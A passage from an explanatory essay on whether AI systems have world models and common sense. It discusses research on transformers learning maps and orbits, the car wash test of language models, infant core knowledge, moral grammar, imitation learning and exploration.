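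The text argument itself has a weakness, because a nearly perfect predictor may be nowhere near having the rules of the world it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that the argument holds for a perfect predictor. In a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence will generate exactly the sequences that the world permits. To show how a nearly perfect predictor can fall short, they give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

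### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then ran a test with a real map. They turned records of New York taxi rides into sequences that give a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes through the city.

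By the standards of the Othello study, all three networks had learned the map. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe could recover the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

But a map also implies that the possible routes onward from an intersection don't depend on how one got there. Vafa and colleagues tested this with pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, checking whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. The researchers also compared pairs of routes that ended at different places. The shortest-route network recognised only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished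 the two places, while the random-wandering network recognised nearly all of them.

The researchers drew a street map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. A few errors in an otherwise sound map would not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

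The incoherence had practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues imposed detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, picked at random, that kept the destination reachable. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid at each rate of replacement.

| Training routes | Never | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
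| Shortest, with altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wanderings | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Mitchell's side of the debate often cites this study. Its networks were trained only on compass directions, with no sentences about New York, so 蒋 goes too far in presenting it as showing that language models know trips only as descriptions and have no mental map. The networks' design also affected the results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers where the original shortest-route network had 12, with about the same total number of parameters, and found that the extra depth brought substantial gains.

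The choice of training routes mattered even more. A network trained only on efficient trips has no examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello: a network trained on random legal games handled imposed moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Ordinary text is probably somewhere in between, because people like to write about things going wrong but seldom write down what everybody knows.

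### Orbits without gravity

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested the comparison with Kepler and Newton directly. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions, in systems it had never seen.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had worked out the law from the orbits should have needed only a few examples, but this one's predictions were badly wrong. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the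 force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When a simple method predicted the forces from the true masses and distances, though, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbit. This could have made the test unfair, so Vafa and colleagues included two force values from every test system in the extra training, which left only the distance to vary. Three of the five formulas still did not contain the distance.

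They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from mid-2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models did not work it out. The failure is mild, and these models are now well behind the best, but it shows that a model can have a law in its training text without using it where it applies.

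### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash should walk or drive there to get their car washed. Many leading models said to walk. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked each model the question ten times. Five models always chose to drive, and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

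Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 28.5% of them chose to walk. Presumably they all knew that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, but they answered quickly and the short distance misled them. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model lacks the knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly when asked plainly, but did so 85% of the time when told to set out the situation and the task first. This remedy is fragile, however. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 100% accuracy over 100 trials, but only 0–30% when they were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

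A right answer is ambiguous too. One model, Perplexity's Sonar, initially chose to drive because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on pairs of questions, much as the Winograd schemas did. In one version of each question an unstated fact rules out the tempting choice, and in the other a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, makes that choice the right one. If *p*A is how often a model takes the more laborious option when it is necessary, and *p*R how often it does so when it isn't, then its selectivity is

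*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always drives and 1 for one that drives only when it has to. On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time the hidden fact applied, but it also took the laborious option in 18% of cases where it didn't need to, so its selectivity was 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, and the people who checked the questions scored 0.87. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which these people largely agreed. Cases like the car wash, where something has to be brought along, remained the hardest. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models' answer was to drive only 46% of the time on average.

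In the most revealing experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how strongly seven models with public weights favoured walking. If a model correctly accounted for the need to bring the car, distance would not affect its answer about the car wash. But in all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve for both destinations, though it was lower for the car wash. Six of them began to recommend driving to the car wash at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car evidently had some influence on the models' answers, but it should have determined them regardless of distance.

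Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reached a similar view using 1,145 questions that contain a practical impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. This score is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that a strong model had failed. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but suppress it, since four of them answered over 90% of the failed questions correctly when asked only about the underlying fact. However, they retested only cases in which a model had noticed the problem and carried on anyway. The result therefore shows that models can fail even after noticing the problem, but not what they knew when they didn't notice it.

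The original question is now nearly useless as a test. When Opper asked models again, they chose the car, and one cited the published results. Variants such as the tyre question are still somewhat useful, but Li and colleagues tested models available in July 2026, which predate Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Given how fast SimpleBench scores rose, the newest models may well do better.

### What is left of the objection

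The evidence suggests that training on text gives a system many partial models of the world, but that the system does not reliably use the right one. The Othello experiments make it hard to maintain that such a system has no world model at all, since a network built one from move lists alone. But the shortest-route network could navigate only as long as nobody interfered, and language models that can describe what a car wash is for still use the distance to choose whether to walk or drive there.

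Having many partial models is not a defect in itself. According to 蒋, Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to assume people have a single world model, because they switch between different ones to suit the task. But a person who takes a wrong turn can usually switch to something that still works. How often the strongest AI systems of late 2026 fail to do so is an open question, and the answer probably changes with every release.

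Critics can also appeal to the strict sense of "world model", in which a system predicts the effects of its own actions. Text often describes what happens if a driver brakes late, but it provides no feedback from a brake pedal. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a team used general-purpose models, without training them for the task, to steer a real car round a simple course in a parking lot. Only one of the four models, GPT-6 Astra, finished, according to *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля* (Макарова, 2026), a Russian account of the test. The car went very slowly, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. This is much easier than driving in traffic, but encyclopaedic understanding, in Chatellier's sense, should not be enough to do it.

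## The case that some knowledge must be built in

LeCun and the researchers who favour text disagree about which data a machine should learn from, but both expect most of its common sense to come from data. Nativists think a learner can't make sense of data about objects and people unless it already has some idea of what an object or a person is. Some nativists are describing children, and others are advising engineers. One can accept either position without the other, since a child might be born with knowledge that a machine has to get from a million hours of video.

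### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke uses the term "core knowledge" for what children start with, a few separate mental systems that each deal with one kind of thing. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) lists four of these domains: number, space, physics and psychology. The physics principles are very general. An object holds together, moves along a continuous path, doesn't pass through other objects and doesn't affect them from a distance. The principles don't cover trays or soup, which a child has to learn about later.

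One argument for this view is that infants must be able to pick out objects before they can learn about them. The eye receives a changing pattern of light. To learn from it that cups fall, an infant has to treat one patch as a cup, and as the same cup that was there a moment ago. If she could do that only after learning about cups, she could never begin. Lake and colleagues report that infants use the principles of motion to divide a scene into objects before they use colour or texture, and that they have these principles by two months, possibly earlier.

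Even two-month-old babies have had time to learn by watching. Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence of what is built in, because an experimenter can control everything they have seen. Experiments on chicks suggest that some expectations about objects need no visual experience. But chicks must manage on their own much sooner than babies, so the same may not be true of humans.

### Start-up software

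Lake, Tenenbaum and colleagues turned this into a research programme for AI. They call the early abilities "start-up software" and focus on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They argue mainly that people learn new things too fast to be starting from nothing. After a few minutes with the Atari game *Frostbite*, people play better than the deep networks of the time did after almost a thousand hours. Someone who first watches an expert can learn to avoid the birds in the game without ever hitting one, because she assumes the expert is trying to do well. If that is right, learning by observation depends on intuitive psychology.

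For physics, one proposal is that the mind contains something like a game engine, the program that works out how things move in a video game. Given a tower of wooden blocks, the engine estimates where the blocks are and simulates what happens next to predict whether the tower will fall. It can also predict what would happen if someone bumped the table or if the grey blocks were made of lead. A neural network called PhysNet matched people at judging from photographs whether real towers would fall, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one task, and only for towers of two to four cubes.

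According to *Growing a Mind in a Machine* in Communications of the ACM, Tenenbaum's physics engine makes the same predictions as people "without any learning going on". The engine can do without learning only because its programmers had already learned the physics. The match also doesn't show that people are born with such an engine, since the adults who judged the towers had decades of experience with falling objects.

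The case for built-in psychology is more interesting, I think it is fair to say, because simple rules fail so quickly there.

Suppose A is walking towards a box and B blocks the way. An observer with the rule "blocking is bad" would disapprove of B. But if the box contains something dangerous that A doesn't know about, B is protecting A, and if A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. Lake and colleagues point out that a list of cues needs a new exception for each case. They prefer a model in which people choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe, so that an observer can infer their wants and beliefs from their behaviour.

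They doubted that such concepts would emerge in networks trained only to predict. The Othello network, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves, is a small counterexample. Today's language models can also explain B's motives in all three cases.

### How PLATO learned about objects

DeepMind's PLATO, from 2022, is a direct test of whether giving a network scenes already divided into objects helps. Its perception module receives a video frame and masks that show which pixels belong to each object, and compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. A second module predicts the codes in the next frame, keeping a separate memory for each object and computing how each one affects the others.

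The researchers supplied the masks and the tracking that kept each object's place in the model from one frame to the next. The model had to learn how to describe an object's appearance and how objects move and interact. It learned this from 300,000 short simulated videos of balls, blocks, ramps and containers.

For comparison, the researchers built a "flat" model that compressed the whole scene into one code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes had together. They tested both models with the violation-of-expectation method. They made the impossible clips by splicing together pieces of possible ones, so both kinds contained exactly the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. This meant a model could not succeed by noticing an odd picture or a sudden jump. The table shows how often each model's prediction error was larger for the impossible clips, where guessing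 would give 50%.

| Principle | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something deflects them | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

A flat model without the object structure performed at chance on three of the five principles, even though its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. PLATO also needed little data. It still averaged 75% when trained on a sixth of the videos, equivalent to 28 hours of viewing. It passed a simulated version of the drawbridge test with objects it had never seen.

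The psychologist Susan Hespos told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far." This is a reasonable reading, but PLATO's input identified the ball coming out from behind a pillar as the one that went in, which already supplied a good part of what it means for objects to persist. This structure was useless by itself, however, since PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events before its predictor had been trained. In preliminary experiments where the training videos looked more like the tests, the flat model also came much closer to PLATO's performance. Object structure may therefore be a substitute for more varied data. That would fit the later success of V-JEPA, which has no object slots, on similar tests.

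### Built-in content and built-in machinery

People often mean different things when they argue about whether a system needs built-in knowledge. Some mean content, which is a belief about the world, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. Others mean machinery, which is a way of learning or storing beliefs, such as a separate memory for each object. One way to tell them apart is to imagine raising the learner in a world where the belief is false. If PLATO had trained on videos in which balls passed through walls, it would presumably have come to expect that, so solidity was not built into it. An infant with Spelke's core knowledge ought to keep being surprised by this, at least for a while, though nobody can run that experiment.

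Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their ingredients are innate or learned. Tenenbaum went further in 2018, describing game engines as an approximation of what evolution has given us. LeCun's JEPA also has a good deal of built-in machinery, so he and the nativists disagree mainly about whether what is built in should include facts about objects.

The line isn't perfectly sharp. Separate slots suit a world of separate things that keep their identity, but it is not obvious which slot spilled soup should go in. Infants seem to cope with this. According to Lake and colleagues, by about six months they expect liquids to pass through barriers that would stop a solid.

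### Giving machines the tests that infants take

In 2018 DARPA started its Machine Common Sense programme, one branch of which tried to build systems with the common sense of infants and toddlers. Engineers worked with developmental psychologists, while a separate team wrote the tests. Moore, Oakes and colleagues report in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* that this team planned to have about 40 tasks on objects, agents and places by the programme's end in 2024.

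The tests varied one feature at a time, as a psychologist would with infants. In a test of continuity, an object crossed the screen in a straight line, moved nearer or farther away, or flew in an arc. The object was familiar or new, passed behind screens or stayed in view, and behaved normally or briefly vanished. Comparing the 24 combinations shows which features make the task harder for a system. The developers could generate practice scenes, but these had to be plausible and leave out some of the shapes and movements in the test.

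On average, the systems did better with straight paths than with arcs, and they judged normal scenes more accurately when nothing hid the object. All of them called a possible event impossible more often than the reverse. A system with this bias can score well on impossible events without understanding them, which is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

DARPA (2022) also reported that the programme had improved robots trained only in simulation, including how they grasped objects and adapted to obstacles. On the psychological side, Akpan (2023) reported that 11-month-old babies outperformed three neural networks in a study led by Moira Dillon at New York University. None of this shows that knowledge has to be built in, because a system that fails a test designed for infants may lack innate knowledge or may just have had too little of the right experience.

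*CogDevelop2K* (2024) tested 46 models that handle both text and images on 12 concepts, from object permanence to understanding intentions, and found that the models developed in the reverse order from humans. Nativists can take this as evidence that the models learned advanced skills without the usual foundations. But the models are now two years old, and the result also suggests that a system can get quite far without those foundations.

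### Moral grammar

In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky argued that children must be born with some of the grammar, because they master rules that nobody teaches them and that they couldn't work out from the sentences they hear alone. Mikhail argues that the same is true of moral rules.

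Mikhail's best-known evidence comes from trolley problems. Most people say a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most also say the bystander may not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though again one person dies and five live. Few can explain why they judge the two cases differently. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse an action into its goal, its means and its side effects, and then apply rules to that analysis. Pushing the man uses his death or injury as a means, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

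Mikhail cites findings that three- and four-year-olds use a person's intention to tell apart two acts with the same result, and that they distinguish moral violations such as hitting from breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. He thinks their experience contains too little evidence for them to have worked out these distinctions.

That last step is hard to establish without measuring the evidence children get. "I didn't mean to" must be one of the most common excuses in homes with small children, and adults regularly decide whether to accept it, so a four-year-old has heard many of these decisions.

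### How a learner could find the narrow rule

Shaun Nichols and colleagues replied to the moral grammarians in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They used the size principle to explain why people tend to take a rule as forbidding what someone does but not what she allows to happen. Tenenbaum had helped to develop this principle in his work on how people generalise from a few examples.

Suppose the care home has a rule about its corridor. On the narrow reading, staff must not put things there, which rules out five kinds of act, such as parking a trolley or leaning a ladder against the wall. On the wide reading, they also must not leave other people's things there, which rules out five more, such as walking past a colleague's trolley without moving it. The new assistant sees the manager scold four people, each for putting something in the corridor.

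All four examples fit both readings. But if the scoldings are a random sample of the breaches, and every kind of breach is equally likely, then each example had a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and only 1/10 under the wide one. For four examples, the probabilities are

(1/5)⁴ = 1/625 and (1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. If the assistant began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 94% confident in the narrow one. If the wide rule were in force, it would be a suspicious coincidence that nobody had got into trouble for walking past. A single scolding for walking past would rule out the narrow rule.

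Nichols and colleagues found that, in recorded conversations with children, the examples of wrongdoing were overwhelmingly about things somebody had done. A statistical learner who heard them would not need to be born with the narrow rule, which forbids doing something but not allowing it, because it would learn that rule from the examples. In a 2017 follow-up, Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols showed that people's preference for narrow rules can change with evidence. Participants who had just learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to interpret a new rule the same way.

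The 16 to 1 ratio depends on the sampling assumption. If the manager scolds only the people she notices, and nobody notices a person walking past a trolley, the four examples would be equally likely under either rule and the ratio would be 1 to 1. Parents may well be in the same position, because a child who throws a toy attracts more attention than one who leaves a toy lying around.

The learner must also be able to think of both rules before she can compare them. To apply the same method to the trolley cases, she would need to distinguish means from side effects. Nichols's reply therefore works against the claim that moral content is innate, but it still requires an ability to analyse actions and doesn't explain where that ability comes from. The distinction between moral content and this ability matters less for a machine, because a language model can learn the relevant concepts from text.

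### Do babies prefer helpers?

If some moral content is innate, it should appear before children could have learned it. The most famous evidence comes from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, in which infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Another character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants both the helper and the character that had pushed down, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

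Other laboratories found the effect often but not always, so 37 of them repeated the experiment together in a project called ManyBabies 4. According to ManyBabies, the project mainly followed a later version of the experiment that used video instead of a live puppet show. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants and could use data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the social condition, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

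Hamlin helped lead the replication and co-wrote the paper that reports it. Michael Frank, another co-author, praised her openness to a result that calls some of her own work into question. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), he argues that the original finding may have been a false positive, but that the new videos may also have been unsuitable, for example because they were too fast. All the infants saw the same set of videos, so the large sample doesn't rule out this second explanation. Frank admits that it isn't very comforting either, since it means that a large group of experts tried to design an experiment that would produce the effect and couldn't. At the least, the original 26 out of 28 is no longer a sensible estimate of how strongly infants prefer helpers.

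Hamlin still thinks that some of this ability is unlearned. In a 2025 study, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues showed five-day-old babies two animations side by side. In both, a ball seemed to be trying to climb a slope. A second ball pushed it up in one animation and down in the other. The babies looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. When the pushed ball showed no sign of moving by itself, looking times did not reliably differ overall. In a preregistered repeat of the helping and hindering test with 18 other babies, 14 again looked longer at the helping. Hamlin said in UBC's *Kindness counts* that newborns sleep a lot, see poorly at a distance and have probably never watched anyone help or hinder.

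These babies were far too young to have learned much about helping, which makes the study better evidence of innateness than the one from 2007. But the study is small and comes from one group, and its repeat had no control condition because the lead researcher was changing universities. It also measured only how long the newborns looked, whereas the older infants chose a character. Longer looking is ambiguous, since researchers interpreted it as surprise in the drawbridge experiment and as preference here. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether the response is moral, since babies might be drawn to agents that go along with what another agent is doing.

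## The case that a learner must act and be corrected

PLATO, V-JEPA 2's encoder and a language model in its first stage of training all learn from a record of what happened, and nothing they do changes what comes next. The five-day-old babies who saw one ball push another up a slope could also only watch. A mathematical argument now also supports Piaget's view that such a learner misses something. According to this argument, a learner can watch for any length of time and still be unable to tell what causes what.

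### Seeing and doing

Suppose the new assistant in the care home notices that the residents tend to talk loudly on afternoons when the lounge television is loud. They may be raising their voices to hear each other over the television, or somebody may be turning it up to hear it over the talk. She keeps a tally for 100 afternoons.

| | Loud talk | Quiet talk |
|---|---|---|
| Loud television | 40 | 10 |
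| Quiet television | 10 | 40 |

If the television drives the talk, the television is loud on half of all afternoons, and the talk is loud on 80% of those afternoons and 20% of the rest. If the talk drives the television, the same figures hold with the two swapped. Both explanations predict the counts in this table, with 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 afternoons when both are loud, 40 when both are quiet, and 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 for each case where only one is loud. Observing another thousand afternoons would make the percentages more precise without favouring either explanation.

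Now she starts turning the television down herself, on afternoons that she picks by tossing a coin. If the television drives the talk, the talk will be loud on only 20% of those afternoons. If the talk drives the television, it will be loud on 50% of them, as before. Causal theorists write *do* for a value that somebody has set, as opposed to one that she has merely found:

P(loud talk | quiet television) = 0.2 under both explanations

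P(loud talk | *do*(quiet television)) = 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the explanation

Watching can sometimes give her most of the answer. Her tally omits the order of events, but she might see the talk get louder a minute before somebody reaches for the remote. That wouldn't settle the question, since something else, such as a visiting choir, might have caused both. She also doesn't have to adjust the television herself. She would learn just as much if a colleague turned it down on random afternoons, but nothing if the colleague turned it down whenever the residents dozed off, because quiet talk would then go with a quiet television whichever one was the cause.

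### Braking because the brake light is on

The simplest way to train a machine by demonstration is to have it predict what an expert did from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can predict the braking almost perfectly from the light while ignoring pedestrians. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked, drives better even though it has less information.

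De Haan and colleagues built working versions of the brake-light thought experiment. They trained networks to imitate expert play in two control tasks and three Atari games, and gave some of them the expert's previous action as well, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks learned to predict the expert's moves in new recordings almost without error. When they had to play for themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In *Pong*, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better but still scored worse.

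They found the same pattern in another group's driving tests in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but when driving, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to let the machine try things. They trained a single network that could work with any of its inputs switched off. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, each a guess about what the expert was responding to. The machine then played using different combinations and recorded its total score. On the two control tasks, it found the right combination within tens of attempts. Asking the expert what she would do in situations where different combinations led to different actions also worked on those tasks, but not on the Atari games.

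Imitation learners still pick up misleading shortcuts from recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and calls the problem a standing hazard. In one case it describes, copying an input solves the imitation task exactly, so no amount of extra data removes the shortcut. Some researchers instead argue that imitators fail because their small mistakes carry them into situations the expert never met. On either explanation, the recordings lack something the machine could get by acting and being corrected.

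### Kittens, Mandarin and screens

In the classic animal experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its harness pulled a second kitten round in a gondola, so both saw much the same scenery. After about 30 hours in the carousel, the walkers put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did none of these reliably, but they caught up after two days of running about in the light.

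The passenger kittens had not learned to connect what they saw with how their own bodies moved. It is less clear that they lacked knowledge of the world, since all of these tests depended on how the kittens moved in response to what they saw. Their quick recovery suggests that they may have learned something from the rides. V-JEPA 2 is somewhat similar, in that it first learned from video and later trained on 62 hours of robot data.

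In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three children's heads. The model received the children's view but had no control over their movements. It did no better than chance on a test of intuitive physics. They suspect that the model also needed information about how the children were moving. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a model trained on over a million hours of mostly ordinary video scored only two percentage points higher. The children also wore the cameras for only about two hours a week.

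The best-known result with human infants is about speech. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with American nine-month-olds for 12 sessions over about four weeks. Afterwards, the infants could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish, about as well as infants in Taiwan could. Other infants, who got the same speakers and material on video or as sound alone, showed no measurable learning.

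The recordings did contain the necessary information, since speech recognition software learns such contrasts from recordings. The infants must have needed something else to use it, perhaps a person who held their attention or responded to them. Toddlers also generally learn less from a screen than from a person in the room, by about half a standard deviation in one pooled analysis, though the difference shrinks with age. In a 2014 experiment by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, two-year-olds learned new verbs from a live video call but not from a recording of the speaker talking to another child, so the screen itself was not the obstacle. These findings are about what gets a small child to learn, and a training program processes recordings without encouragement.

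### Do current models explore?

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks of language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that these models pass on what people have already discovered. Discovering something new requires testing ideas against the world and finding out when they are wrong, and nothing in the models' training was designed for that.

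They tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which one can trace around; and a stove. In a comparison task, the question was which object goes best with a compass.

| | Picked the associated object when asked what goes together | Picked the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
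|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |

GPT-4 scored less than two standard errors below the children, so even in 2023 the best model was not clearly worse than a child. The task also involves no exploration, because participants can't try out the teapot.

A second line of work used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds who were free to play with it worked out which blocks made it light up. Language models given a description of the children's tests did not work out the underlying rule.

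Newer models do much better on this second kind of problem. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also co-authored, used a renamed detector with four objects. Any one of the right objects switches the detector on under the easier rule, but the harder rule requires all of them together. GPT-5, choosing its own tests, found both the objects and the rule in 24 of 24 trials with the easier rule and 22 of 24 with the harder one. The adults' scores were 48 of 51 and 34 of 51. The paper says models still trail the best human explorers on the harder rule, but it defines the best explorers as people who got everything right. Weaker models did badly, and one solved the harder rule in only 1 of 24 trials.

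In that study, some adults only watched another participant's tests and results. On the harder rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, against 69% of those who ran the tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so the causal limit on observation can't explain the difference. Presumably people choose tests that answer their own questions, and a watcher has different questions. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Only 12% of them succeeded, so this was apparently worse than only watching.

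Games without instructions are a broader test of exploration. In March, ARC Prize (2026), an organisation that sets tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems at the time scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. In one run where it kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These games have fixed rules and definite goals, which care homes do not. Still, it is no longer reasonable to say that language models can't explore.

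Repurposing tools may still be a weakness. Nobody seems to have repeated the teapot test on the newest models, but *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 14,000 similar problems. The models could often pick a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part of it and why it would work. This is a stricter test than the one Yiu and colleagues gave the children. Models can also be slow to abandon a rule that has stopped working. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) changed the detector's rule midway, and agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when extra software alerted them to signs of the change.

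### System A, System B and a switch between them

LeCun himself doesn't think watching is enough. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) divide learning into System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns from action. Self-supervised learning is a System A method. System B learns by trial and error towards a goal, which is how babies start learning to walk, rather than by imitating anyone.

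They list each system's weaknesses. System A needs an expert to choose its data and decide what it should predict. It cannot choose what to look at next, its knowledge is not connected to actions it could take, and it has trouble telling correlation from causation. System B needs a great many attempts to learn even simple things. It performs poorly when there are many possible actions, and somebody has to give it a well-specified reward.

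System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A world model from System A lets System B simulate actions before taking them, much as Craik suggested, while System B can turn the camera towards whatever System A predicts worst, or poke an object to see if it moves. A third component, System M, would control when to watch, when to act and what to learn from. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and follow rules fixed in advance, as evolution might have fixed them in animals. At present, engineers make these decisions, and a model learns "essentially *nothing*" once it is in use.

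Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that System M is only a sketch. It would automate the choice between watching and acting, but System B would still need a source of reward. They mention that System A might one day infer goals or rewards from video.

### Other people's experiments

A learner can see interventions without acting itself, because video is full of people doing things. A thousand clips of cooks turning a knob show a thousand interventions on a stove, but the clips don't come with a list of what the cooks did.

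Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, try to recover that list. One network, *g*, looks at the summaries of two successive frames, *s*ₜ and *s*ₜ₊₁, and produces a short code, *z*ₜ, for what happened between them. A second network, *p*, has to predict the later frame from the earlier ones and the code. Training minimises

‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *p*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ)‖₁ where *z*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

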